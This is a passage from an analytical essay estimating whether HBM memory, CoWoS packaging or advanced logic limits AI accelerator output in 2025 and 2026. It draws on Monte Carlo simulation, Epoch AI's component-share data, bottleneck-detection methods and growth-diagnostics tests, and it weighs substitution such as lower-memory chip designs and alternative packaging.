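Ignoring a positive correlation between the estimates means underestimating expected output and overstating the uncertainty about which input is the limiting factor. It also makes the range of possible outputs too narrow, because a shared error moves every ceiling in the same direction.

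Packaging yield is the clearest source of correlation because it enters all three ceilings. The analyst should draw it once per run and use the same value in each formula. If the maker's packaging yield is equally likely to be 95% or 80%, and nothing else is uncertain, HBM is the limit at either yield. Output is then 0.950 million or 0.800 million chips, so expected output is 0.875 million.

If the analyst draws the yield separately for each ceiling, a quarter of the runs combine a 95% yield for HBM with an 80% yield for packaging. This is impossible, because both inputs go through the same packaging line. In those runs, the packaging ceiling (0.896 million) is below the HBM ceiling (0.950 million), so packaging appears to have a 25% chance of being the limiting factor when the true chance is zero. Expected output also falls to 0.862 million.

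In practice, only part of each ceiling's error is shared. If a 10% error in packaging yield is part of the 15% error in each of the maker's ceilings, the correlation between the errors is about 0.44. HBM is then the limit in about 76% of cases, and expected output is about 0.928 million.

Correlations can also come from the way an analyst gathers evidence. If the HBM and packaging figures come from the same optimistic supplier, both will be too high. An analyst who estimates TSMC's wafer and packaging sales by dividing up its total revenue creates a negative correlation, because any amount wrongly assigned to one is subtracted from the other.

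Ross dealt with a shared error when estimating the daily peak in the number of people using a dial-up internet service. The model compared 144 points in the day, ten minutes apart, and multiplied demand at all of them by one random number per day to allow for uncertainty about how busy the whole day would be. Treating the points as independent then gave a peak that was clearly too high.

A forecast of AI training shows how both effects can matter outside chip production. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated how much computation four constraints would allow in a single training run by 2030:

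| Constraint | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Its headline figure was 2 × 10²⁹, the middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale. The ranges overlap, so the expected minimum should be lower. If each range is a 90% interval of a normal distribution on that scale and the errors are independent, Clark's method gives about 1.3 × 10²⁹, roughly a third less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the power and chip estimates share assumptions about how long training lasts and what fraction of the supply one company can obtain.

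### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI also runs a Monte Carlo simulation for its chip component data, but it doesn't take a minimum because it starts with an estimate of output, the number of chips that designers sold or had in production. The simulation then works backwards to find what share of each input those chips used.

Epoch AI runs 10,000 draws, according to its *FAQ*. In each draw, it picks a value for every uncertain parameter from a triangular distribution, which rises linearly to the most likely value and then falls linearly. It then calculates how much of each input the chips used and divides that by the supply. It reports the median share and a 90% interval. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the four US designers' share at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS packaging and 10% of advanced logic.

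Counting how often each input has the largest share in a draw would bring this closer to a simulation of the minimum, because the input with the largest share would run out first. If the designers used 90% of the HBM, they could have made at most 1/0.90, or 1.11, times as many chips of the same mix. Packaging would have allowed 1.15 times as many and logic 10 times. The fraction of draws in which an input has the largest share would give its probability of being the limit. The calculation assumes that the four designers could have bought all the remaining supply, which export controls and long-term contracts may have prevented.

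Some draws produce a share above 100%. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI found that the designers' estimated use of HBM exceeded world supply in about 5% of draws, while their estimated use of packaging did so in almost none. Companies can't use more of an input than is supplied, apart from parts held over from earlier periods. These draws combine values that can't all be right, such as a high estimate of chips made and a low estimate of HBM supply.

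The 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use exceeds 100% of the HBM supply suggests that the 10% left over in the central estimate was probably real and went to other buyers or into stock. If the errors are roughly normal, it implies a standard deviation of about six percentage points around the 90%. The 5% is not the chance that HBM was scarce, because HBM could have been the limiting factor in every draw, including those where the four designers used only 85% of it, if other buyers took the rest.

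Estimates for single quarters are less certain. In the first quarter of 2025, the designers' estimated share of packaging was 99%, and Epoch AI reports that their use exceeded supply in a meaningful share of draws. Their estimated share of HBM in the fourth quarter was 97%, but this depends heavily on the assumption that Nvidia's unfinished chips and most of its unsold ones used their memory in that quarter. The remaining 1% of packaging and 3% of HBM are too small to show that there was any spare supply.

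Drawing every parameter independently can also make the intervals too narrow. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both use CoWoS-L packaging, for example, so if the yield estimate for one is too high, the estimate for the other probably is too. Suppose two chips use equal amounts of HBM and each estimate has a 10% error. The error in the total is about 7% if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch AI does link some parameters. When it divides AMD's unsold chips among three quarters, it adjusts the shares in each draw so that they add up to 100%.

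An analyst simulating the minimum can use the same check to discard impossible runs before calculating the next quarter's ceilings. A run is impossible if it implies that the invented maker used more HBM last quarter than it received or had in stock. The remaining runs will tend to have higher HBM supply or lower use per chip, and so a higher HBM ceiling. If the analyst discards a large share of the runs, at least one of the original ranges is probably wrong.

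## Checking from evidence that the input really binds

In the simulation of the invented maker, HBM was the limiting factor 64% of the time. That result depends on the analyst's estimates of supply and use per chip, and more runs can't correct a mistake in those estimates. The analyst can check the result against evidence not used in the calculation, such as idle machines, prices and buyers' efforts to get more of an input. If HBM is the limit, packaging lines should sometimes stand idle for lack of memory, and buyers should be willing to pay extra for more of it.

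### Blocked and starved machines

Engineers look for a factory's bottleneck by recording which machines wait. A machine is starved when it has no parts to work on, and blocked when it has finished a part but has nowhere to put it. On a line with one slow machine, the machines after it are often starved, and those before it are often blocked because unfinished parts fill the space in front of the slow one.

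Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, defined the bottleneck as the machine whose speed has the largest effect on the line's output. This is in effect the machine with the highest shadow price, and the definition works even when several machines affect output. For the invented maker, 10% more HBM raised expected output by about 6%, while 10% more packaging raised it by about 2%. HBM is therefore the bottleneck by this definition, even though packaging is sometimes the limit.

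But engineers can't measure these effects on a running line or calculate them efficiently. Kuo and colleagues therefore worked out a rule that finds the bottleneck from how often each machine is blocked and starved, without needing to know the line's output.

Christoph Roser found another method by accident while working at Toyota's research laboratories in Japan. A bug made his simulation add up all the time a machine spent working between waits, instead of the time it spent on each part. One machine's figure came out about 10,000 times too high, and that machine turned out to be the slowest on the line. *A Practical Bottleneck Detection Method* (Roser, 2001) turned this into a rule that the bottleneck is the machine with the longest average active period, which is a stretch of time without waiting.

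Roser's later explanation on AllAboutLean, *Mathematically Accurate Bottleneck Detection 1*, gives an example with eight machines that each take about five minutes per part. One machine ran for about 15,000 minutes on average before it had to wait, while the others made only a part or two. A machine under repair counts as active because the rest of the line is waiting for it. A machine that makes defective parts also counts as active, so the method can identify a packaging line with poor yield as the bottleneck.

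The bottleneck can also move. Roser's *Active Period Bottleneck Detection* defines the bottleneck at any moment as the machine whose current active period is the longest. When one machine's long active period overlaps with the start of another's, the bottleneck is shifting between them, and neither machine is waiting during the overlap.

An accelerator's inputs meet on the packaging line, so the stocks around that line should indicate which input is short:

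| What is short | Stocks that should build up | Packaging lines |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Logic dies | Partly idle |
| Logic | HBM | Partly idle |
| Packaging | Logic dies and HBM | Full |
| Customers | Finished chips | Full at first, then partly idle |

Nvidia's accounts, combined with Epoch AI's assumptions, imply that it held about $1.4 billion of HBM in January 2026, or roughly two weeks' supply at its late-2025 rate of use. A stock that small is consistent with a memory shortage, but it could also be an ordinary reserve. The estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI allows for HBM to make up anywhere from 30% to 70% of Nvidia's raw materials for GPUs.

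The accounts suggest that a lack of customers limited sales of some chips. AMD's stock of finished goods rose from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion during 2025, and Epoch AI notes that demand for AMD's MI325X accelerator was weaker than expected. AMD also makes ordinary processors, so only part of this stock was accelerators. Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s are a clearer case. Nvidia was waiting for permission to export them to China, so more HBM would not have helped sell them.

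### The four designers' shares of supply

TSMC doesn't publish how long its machines sit idle. The nearest public substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of each input that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. The table combines these shares with the midpoints of the reported ranges for packaging capacity.

| Quarter | Packaging capacity (wafers) | Share of packaging | Packaging wafers used | Share of HBM |
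|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 104,000 | 98% | 102,000 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 | 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 | about 80% |
| Q3 2025 | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 | 97% |

The four designers' share of HBM stayed between 64% and 68% in 2024. Their share of advanced logic was about 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The HBM share for the second quarter of 2025 is less certain than the other quarterly shares because it comes from subtracting the other three quarters from Epoch AI's annual total.

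By these figures, packaging capacity was nearly full around the start of 2025 but had slack from the spring onward, while the four designers' share of the HBM on the market grew to almost all of it. Nvidia accounts for most of that growth. Its share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, partly because its newer GPUs carry more memory and partly because export controls shut out Chinese buyers.

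Epoch AI's pages give slightly different annual figures. Its current methodology puts the four designers' share in 2025 at about 90% of HBM, 87% of packaging and 10% of logic. An older Epoch AI page gives over 90% for both HBM and packaging, and about 12% for logic. The figures differ mainly because the older page compares the chips of 2025 with inputs from an earlier period, such as logic wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. Supply was growing, so the earlier period had less of each input, with about 600,000 packaging wafers instead of 645,000 and about 3.35 million logic wafers instead of 3.8 million. Dividing the current estimates of use by these smaller supplies raises the packaging share from 87% to 93% and the logic share from 10% to 11%.

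The older version also adds the change in each company's inventory over the year, while the current one uses inventory at a single date. Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement of the data gives a third figure, about 11% of logic for 2024 and 2025. These differences are too small to change the overall finding that AI chips use most of the packaging and memory but only about a tenth of the logic.

### From share to scarcity

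A buyer that takes a small part of the output of a factory running at full capacity can get more by outbidding other customers. If the four designers wanted 20% more logic wafers than they used in 2025, they would need another 2% of world supply, and the other customers would have to give up about 2% of theirs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the designers already had 97% of the HBM. Buying every remaining stack would have raised their use by only 3%. To get more than that, they had to wait for memory makers to add capacity.

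But a high share doesn't always mean an input is scarce. Epoch AI measures packaging supply by capacity, so a share of 99% means the lines were almost full. It measures HBM supply by sales, so if the four designers were the only buyers, their share would be 100% even if half the memory makers' lines stood idle. The 97% therefore shows only that other companies bought very little. The case for a shortage depends on separate evidence, such as SK Hynix and Micron having sold out for the year.

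An input can also be in short supply even when AI chips use a low share of it. The 10% figure for logic covers TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes together, but a chip designed for 3 nanometres can use only the 3-nanometre supply. Outbidding other customers also takes time when they already have contracts for their wafers.

The same problem affects packaging. Epoch AI cites industry reports that inventory of CoWoS-S, the older type, built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell GPUs need, stayed in short supply. The 14% to 17% of packaging left over after the first quarter may therefore have been mostly a type that Nvidia couldn't use for its main product. An analyst with separate capacity figures for the two types should treat them as two inputs.

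For memory, the result depends on whether the analyst measures the four designers' share of HBM or of all DRAM. They took 97% of HBM in late 2025, but HBM is only about 9% of the world's DRAM in 2026. If memory makers could quickly convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, AI companies could get more HBM by outbidding PC and phone makers, as with logic. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which suggests they don't expect conversion to be quick enough.

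### Four tests from growth economics

Economists who advise developing countries have a similar problem. A country may lack savings, schools and roads at once, and its government can't fix everything. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to start with the constraint that has the highest shadow price, and compares Brazil with El Salvador to show how to find it.

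Both countries had low savings and slow growth. In Brazil, the overnight interest rate was more than 30% above inflation in 1998, and economic growth rose and fell with the availability of foreign money. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When remittances from Salvadorans abroad rose sharply, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. The economists concluded that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil but not El Salvador, where businesses couldn't find enough profitable investments.

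They found the same contrast in education. Workers in both countries had few years of schooling, but an extra year raised wages far more in Brazil, which suggests education was scarcer there relative to demand. In both comparisons, the amount of the input alone would have been misleading.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a paper known as the "Mindbook", described how to carry out such a diagnosis. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, takes from it four signs that a constraint is binding:

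1. Its shadow price is high.
2. Output changes noticeably when the constraint eases or tightens.
3. People try to get round it.
4. Those who need the input least do better than others.

The Mindbook treats these signs as evidence that changes a probability, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the analyst starts with the 64% chance from the simulation that HBM is the invented maker's limit. The analyst then learns that the maker has offered to pay for a new production line at its memory supplier. If such an offer has a 50% chance of happening when HBM is the limit and a 5% chance when it isn't, the probability rises to

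0.64 × 0.50 ÷ (0.64 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.05) = 95%

Now suppose the only news is the memory supplier's statement that demand is very strong. If the supplier would say so 90% of the time when HBM is the limit and 60% of the time when it isn't, the probability that HBM is the limit rises only to 73%. The percentages are invented, but evidence counts for much less if the analyst would probably have seen it even when HBM wasn't the limit.

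Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that the method seldom produces priorities in practice, because almost every issue is a major constraint in some context. The same can happen with chips if an analyst looks for signs of shortage in only one input. Applying each test to all the inputs and comparing the results reduces this risk.

Lippolis also mentions Aghion and Durlauf's criticism that the method can't deal with cases where something lacks both supply and demand. An analyst studying AMD in 2025 would have had this difficulty, because the company was buying scarce memory while some of its finished accelerators may have gone unsold.

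### Applying the tests to 2025

Prices are hard to use as a test because chip makers buy most inputs under contracts that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Epoch AI calculated this spending from assumed prices for each generation of HBM, so the rise in memory's share doesn't show that its market price rose. Much of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip, which doesn't by itself mean that memory was scarce.

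The contract price can also be far below the shadow price. Suppose the invented maker sells its chip for $20,000 and has already paid for spare logic and packaging. Each chip uses 8.42 stacks of HBM, so one more stack, bought for $360, brings in about $2,375 in sales. With a gap that large, the maker could sensibly offer its supplier something besides a higher price, such as money for a new factory. The reported offers to SK Hynix are therefore better evidence of a high shadow price than HBM's share of costs is.

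The response of output is easier to measure. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, packaging capacity grew by 20% and the four designers' use of it grew by 21%. In the next quarter, capacity grew by another 20%, but use barely changed. Like the extra savings in El Salvador, the extra packaging had no visible effect, which suggests that packaging was no longer the limit by the spring of 2025.

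The result is uncertain for two reasons. The capacity figures assume steady growth between year-end reports, so the result would change if a new line opened earlier or later than assumed. The US also restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia would have needed less packaging once it stopped making H20s, even if packaging was still short for other chips.

Memory does not appear to have become the limiting input at once, either. If the four designers used only about 80% of HBM in the second quarter, neither input was close to running out. CoWoS-L may have limited Nvidia, or the quarterly estimates may be wrong. The evidence that memory was the limit is stronger for the end of the year. From the third quarter to the fourth, the world's HBM supply grew by $1.7 billion and the four designers' use of it grew by $2.1 billion, so they took all the new memory and some that other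 buyers had been getting. This estimate also has a weakness, because it assigns most of Nvidia's year-end stock of unfinished chips to the fourth quarter.

Companies also tried to work around the shortages of packaging and memory. SPIL and Amkor took packaging work that TSMC lacked the capacity to do, and other companies built up stocks to protect themselves against a memory shortage. AMD's inventory of raw materials grew by 159% in 2025, from about $350 million to $909 million, while its inventory of unfinished products grew by only 11%. Epoch AI assumes that much of the raw material for accelerators is HBM. Nvidia said it was adding to its inventory and ordering parts with long lead times early. Stockpiling is ambiguous evidence, though, because companies do it when they fear a shortage, and it can cause one.

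The last test gives the wrong answer if the analyst applies it directly to chips. It implies that chips with little memory should do best when memory is the limit, but the B300, which has 288 GB, made up 63% of Nvidia's GPU sales in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia also tripled its spending on HBM that year, while the market only doubled.

The test assumes that every buyer faces the same memory shortage on the same terms, but Nvidia could get more memory than its rivals, and customers wanted the B300 enough to make the memory worth its price. Counting computing power instead of chips fits a memory limit slightly better, because the B300 delivers more arithmetic per gigabyte than the H200 it was replacing. But the B200 delivers even more, and the B300 was displacing it too. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that memory was the limit.

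| Test | Packaging, around the start of 2025 | HBM, late 2025 | Logic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | No clear price evidence | Customers reportedly offered to pay for new lines | Designers could outbid other buyers |
| Output responds to supply | Yes, until about the second quarter | Yes | Can't tell, because most wafers went to other products |
| Attempts to get round it | Some work went to other packaging firms | Companies built up stocks | Little evidence |
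| Low users do better | No clear evidence | No | No clear evidence |

The evidence as a whole supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the limit moved from packaging to memory during 2025, but it can't date the shift to within a quarter. Futurum Group, an industry research firm, had expected both packaging and HBM to remain critical bottlenecks in the second half of the year. It was right about HBM, but its packaging forecast was right only if CoWoS-L was the kind of packaging that limited output.

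### What binds in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of shares stop at the end of 2025. For 2026, an analyst has to rely on prices, reports of sold-out capacity and companies' own statements.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out. The newsletter TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that added packaging capacity didn't shorten the wait for AI chips in the first half of the year, because HBM had become the limit. This applies the response test again and supports the same conclusion as the 2025 data. TechSoda adds that in June, Nvidia approved three suppliers of HBM4, the memory for its Rubin GPUs, after buying almost entirely from SK Hynix. Nvidia would have had less reason to approve three suppliers at once if it had all the memory it needed, although it may also have wanted to negotiate a lower price.

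Prices for 2026 are stronger evidence of a shortage of memory in general than of HBM specifically. Market forecasts imply that HBM costs no more per gigabyte than Epoch AI assumes for the B200, while ordinary DRAM has become far more expensive. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes memory shortages across industries to demand for HBM. Ordinary DRAM is now profitable enough that memory makers have less reason to make HBM, so AI companies can no longer count on getting all the new capacity.

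Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. That 13% share is evidence of a serious shortage, but it doesn't separate HBM from ordinary memory or other parts.

There is also a good case that 3-nanometre logic is the limiting input. If TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have run above their official capacity since the summer, as Chiam and colleagues expected, they pass Roser's test because they aren't waiting for anything. But the lines also make phone chips, and the same analysts' figures imply that phone makers planned to use about 436,000 of their wafers in 2026. AI companies could in principle buy some of these, which they can't do with HBM that already goes to AI chips. As long as that is possible, logic limits AI chip output less strictly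 than memory does, though more strictly than it did in 2025.

The evidence about packaging is conflicting. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity extremely tight in July, around the time TechSoda described it as catching up with demand. Both could be right if TSMC's packaging lines were full but there was not enough memory to supply another line.

EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, published on December 4, 2026, reports that Broadcom has identified optical components and circuit boards as limits, in addition to shortages of wafers and packaging. The article doesn't quote Broadcom or say when the company made the statement. Optical components connect chips in a data centre, so a shortage of them would not limit output counted in packages, but it could limit the number of chips that customers can put to work. Despite its shortages,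 Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter than in the second.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, packaging and HBM as in tight supply since 2023, and the electronic components distributor Fusion Worldwide lists the same three as under pressure. Several inputs can be tight at once even if only one limits output, because companies order inputs in matching amounts. The invented maker has enough HBM for 0.950 million chips, so it needs only 62,500 of the 70,000 packaging wafers it could use each quarter. If its packaging supplier sells the other 7,500 to another customer, the memory and packaging suppliers can both truthfully tell investors that they have sold out, but one more packaging wafer would not help the maker produce another chip.

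Different companies can also have different limits. Nvidia could be short of HBM while Broadcom is short of wafers, and then more of either would raise world output. Or the limit may be shifting from one input to another, as in Roser's overlapping periods. Nvidia's move to Rubin adds to demand for 3-nanometre wafers while HBM is still scarce.

Most of the people who describe these shortages have something to gain from them:

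| Speaker | What it calls short | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Its own packaging | Encourages customers to order early, but may drive some to Intel or Samsung |
| Memory makers | HBM | Supports high prices and advance payments |
| Fusion Worldwide | Packaging, HBM and 3-nanometre wafers | Worried buyers place more orders with distributors |
| Broadcom | Wafers, packaging, optical parts and circuit boards | Blames suppliers for any missed sales, and presses them to expand |
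| Microsoft | Components in general | Explains higher spending to investors |

TSMC and the memory makers were probably telling the truth when they said their capacity was full, and executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits. But a supplier would often call its product scarce even if another input were the real limit, so such a statement, like the one in the Bayes example, should change the estimate only a little. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as a memory maker admitting to unsold HBM, would be stronger evidence, and so are actions that cost money. A customer that offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines stands to waste money if HBM isn't the limit, although the public knows of these offers only through press reports.

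HBM is therefore still the most likely limit on world accelerator output in late 2026. AI companies can get more logic by outbidding other industries, but they can't get much more HBM that way, and TechSoda's account suggests that more packaging has not led to faster deliveries. The evidence is weaker than for late 2025, when there were quarterly estimates of use to compare with supply. Logic on the 3-nanometre process is the next most likely limit, and may already be the limit for Broadcom. The first sign that it had replaced HBM as the limit worldwide would probably be HBM piling up at packaging plants while customers waited for logic dies.

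## Allowing for substitution between inputs

A shortage of HBM gives chip companies a reason to use a different memory, design chips that need less HBM, or persuade a factory to make HBM instead of something else. The minimum rule fails when they can do any of these, because it treats both the supply of each input and the amount in each chip as fixed.

### Between fixed proportions and free substitution

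Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If memory becomes 1% more expensive relative to logic, producers use about σ% less memory relative to logic. The constant-elasticity production function, which Kenneth Arrow and three other economists published in 1961, turns this into a formula for output. For memory and logic it can be written as

output = (w × M^r + (1 − w) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

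M and L are the memory and logic ceilings under the original design, and w is memory's share of the cost when the two ceilings are equal. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes min(M, L), the minimum rule. As σ approaches one, it becomes M^w × L^(1−w), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is infinite, output is the weighted average of the two ceilings.

Suppose both ceilings are 1 million chips, w is ½, and the memory supply then halves. If σ = 0.5, then r = −1 and output falls to 1 ÷ (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 0.67 million chips.

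| σ | Memory halves (millions) | Memory halves, logic doubles (millions) | Memory halves, logic unlimited (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.13 | no ceiling |

Halving the memory cuts output by 50% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero, 33% when it is 0.5 and 29% when it is one. The last column matters more for finding bottlenecks because, whenever σ is below one, the scarce input still caps output however much of the other input is added, though the cap is higher than the minimum rule implies.

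Output here has to mean useful computing, because a count of packages would miss the performance lost when a chip has less memory. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is hard to estimate for AI chips because companies substitute in a few large steps, such as switching to a new type of memory, rather than gradually. It is usually more informative to estimate how long each possible step would take, how much performance it would lose, and which input would run short next.

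### A part that does the job less well

Huawei's Ascend 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 intended for prefill, probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. Epoch AI infers this partly because the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM at the start of 2026. A purported photograph of the chip also shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

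The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the older Ascend 910C, but only half the bandwidth. By the roofline model, it is about as fast as the 950DT at prefill on long prompts but 60% slower at decode.

Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026. At that time, Epoch AI expected the 950DT to follow in the second half of the year. The 950PR's weaker memory therefore let Huawei ship new chips two or three quarters earlier, not counting the time it took to design a package around that memory.

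This substitution has a limit because serving users requires decode as well as prefill. Suppose a data centre's HBM chips spend 40% of their time on prefill and 60% on decode. If the operator moves all the prefill to chips like the 950PR, the HBM chips can serve 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as many users. Beyond that point, HBM is the limit again, and adding more 950PRs doesn't increase the number of users served. Each 950PR also uses as much logic as a 950DT, so making more of them increases demand for SMIC's wafers.

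Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory and has the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies may already use it for prefill. But the replacement memory can also be in short supply. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia would get only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needs for the CPUs that accompany its GPUs under the three big memory makers' early plans for 2027.

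### Less of the scarce input in each chip

Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra accelerator with 1 TB of HBM, but by August 2026 it was reportedly testing versions with as little as 192 or 256 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Comparing these versions with the 1 TB design may overstate the reduction, because that design had four compute dies and 16 memory stacks, and some of the test versions have fewer stacks. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, compares the test versions with the current Rubin, which has 288 GB, making the reduction 11% to 33%. A fixed supply of HBM would support 12.5% more GPUs at 256 GB each than at 288 GB, and 50% more at 192 GB.

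Nvidia can lower the specification in two ways, which have different drawbacks. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) lists them as using fewer layers in each stack (eight instead of twelve) and using an older generation of memory (HBM4 instead of HBM4E).

An eight-layer stack uses a third fewer memory dies than a twelve-layer stack, so the same supply of dies makes 50% more stacks. Each GPU then has less memory capacity but not necessarily less bandwidth, because bandwidth depends on the stack's connections, not its height. An operator might therefore need more GPUs to hold a large model.

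Going back to HBM4 would make the memory slower. TrendForce expects each connection to carry 11 to 12 gigabits per second with HBM4, which is 14% to 31% less than the 14 to 16 it expects with HBM4E. It thinks Nvidia cares more about speed than about the number of GPUs it ships, and so would rather give up layers. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia was moving toward fewer layers.

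This kind of substitution is slow. Nvidia kept to twelve layers of HBM4E until the middle of 2026 and then began evaluating alternatives for a product due in the second half of 2027. A memory shortage in one year therefore changes the chips that customers receive a year or more later. Substitution can't stretch the memory supply for chips already in production.

Using less memory per chip can also make another input the limit. Suppose the invented maker redesigns its chip to use seven HBM stacks instead of eight. Its HBM ceiling rises from 0.950 million chips to 1.086 million, but packaging limits output to 1.064 million. Total arithmetic output rises by 12%, while total memory bandwidth falls by 2% because some stacks go unused. Cutting each chip further, to four stacks, would not raise output above 1.064 million chips. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Huawei, whose limit could move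 from memory to SMIC's wafers if its chips used less memory.

In June 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had already made this trade, halving the low-power DRAM in each Vera Rubin module so that it could ship more modules. If Nvidia needed this DRAM only for these modules, a supply that covered 60% of the modules it originally planned would now cover 120%. TrendForce warns against reading the cut as a fall in demand.

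### Another supplier or process

Companies that can't get enough CoWoS packaging from TSMC can have their dies packaged elsewhere. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the shortage has sent extra work to Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and that Intel is offering EMIB-T as an alternative, particularly for custom chips from Google and Amazon. Nvidia needs these alternatives less. Bajarin (2026), in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, estimates that Nvidia secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of TSMC's expected output, along with most of the capacity TSMC later added to its plans.

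How long a switch takes probably depends on how similar the two processes are. A packaging company that performs some of the steps in TSMC's own process can take on overflow without a new chip design. EMIB-T connects the dies differently, so chip designers would have to plan for it when designing the package. They finalise most chips one to three years in advance.

EMIB-T's known drawback is its lower yield, reportedly about 90%. A line with that yield still adds output when packaging is the limit, but using it reduces output when memory is the limit. For example, the invented maker has enough HBM to start 1 million packages a quarter, and at a 95% yield it finishes 950,000. If it sent 200,000 of those packages to a supplier with a 90% yield, it would finish only 940,000.

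A second supplier raises the limit on chip output only while it has spare capacity, and the alternative suppliers are also filling up. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, July 2026) reported that other packaging companies and makers of older types of chips were raising prices as AI demand spread to them.

### Capacity taken from other products

Jishnu and Ansari (2026), analysts at S&P Global, point out that the same production lines make both HBM and the standard DRAM in servers and PCs. Memory makers can therefore produce more HBM without building a new factory, but this leaves less standard DRAM for other buyers. The accelerator loses no performance, because it still gets the memory it was designed for.

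Bajarin estimates that one wafer of HBM takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the current standard type. HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM output by bits in 2026, so at these ratios it uses 23% to 28% of DRAM wafers. To make 50% more HBM with no new capacity, memory makers would have to cut the world's output of ordinary DRAM by 15% to 20%.

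Prices determine whether manufacturers will use wafers for HBM or ordinary DRAM. If a gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and sells for $15, a wafer earns more as ordinary DRAM once ordinary DRAM sells for over $5 per gigabyte. If HBM uses four times as much capacity per gigabyte, the threshold is $3.75. HBM's extra stacking and testing costs lower the threshold further.

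Ordinary memory has passed this point. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* cites TrendForce's finding that server memory modules have become more profitable than HBM, so memory makers can move capacity back to DRAM if HBM buyers refuse their prices. AI companies can still get more HBM over time by paying more, but this displaces some of the server memory that their own data centres need.

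Switching memory production to HBM takes months, even on lines already equipped for it. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it. If a memory maker is short of stacking equipment, it has to install more first.

### Accelerators without HBM

Some companies avoid HBM altogether. Cerebras turns an entire silicon wafer into one processor and keeps data in memory built into that wafer. Cerebras' second-quarter *Form 8-K* (2026) states that its machines use no HBM, no CoWoS packaging and no 3-nanometre logic. If these machines were close substitutes for GPUs, a shortage of those three inputs should have helped Cerebras take sales from Nvidia.

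Cerebras's sales are still small compared with Nvidia's. Its revenue was $510 million in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $211 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), or about 0.2% of the $96.2 billion that Nvidia earned in one quarter of that year. Cerebras also grew more slowly, at 55% over the year compared with Nvidia's 106%, even though Nvidia needs all the scarce inputs.

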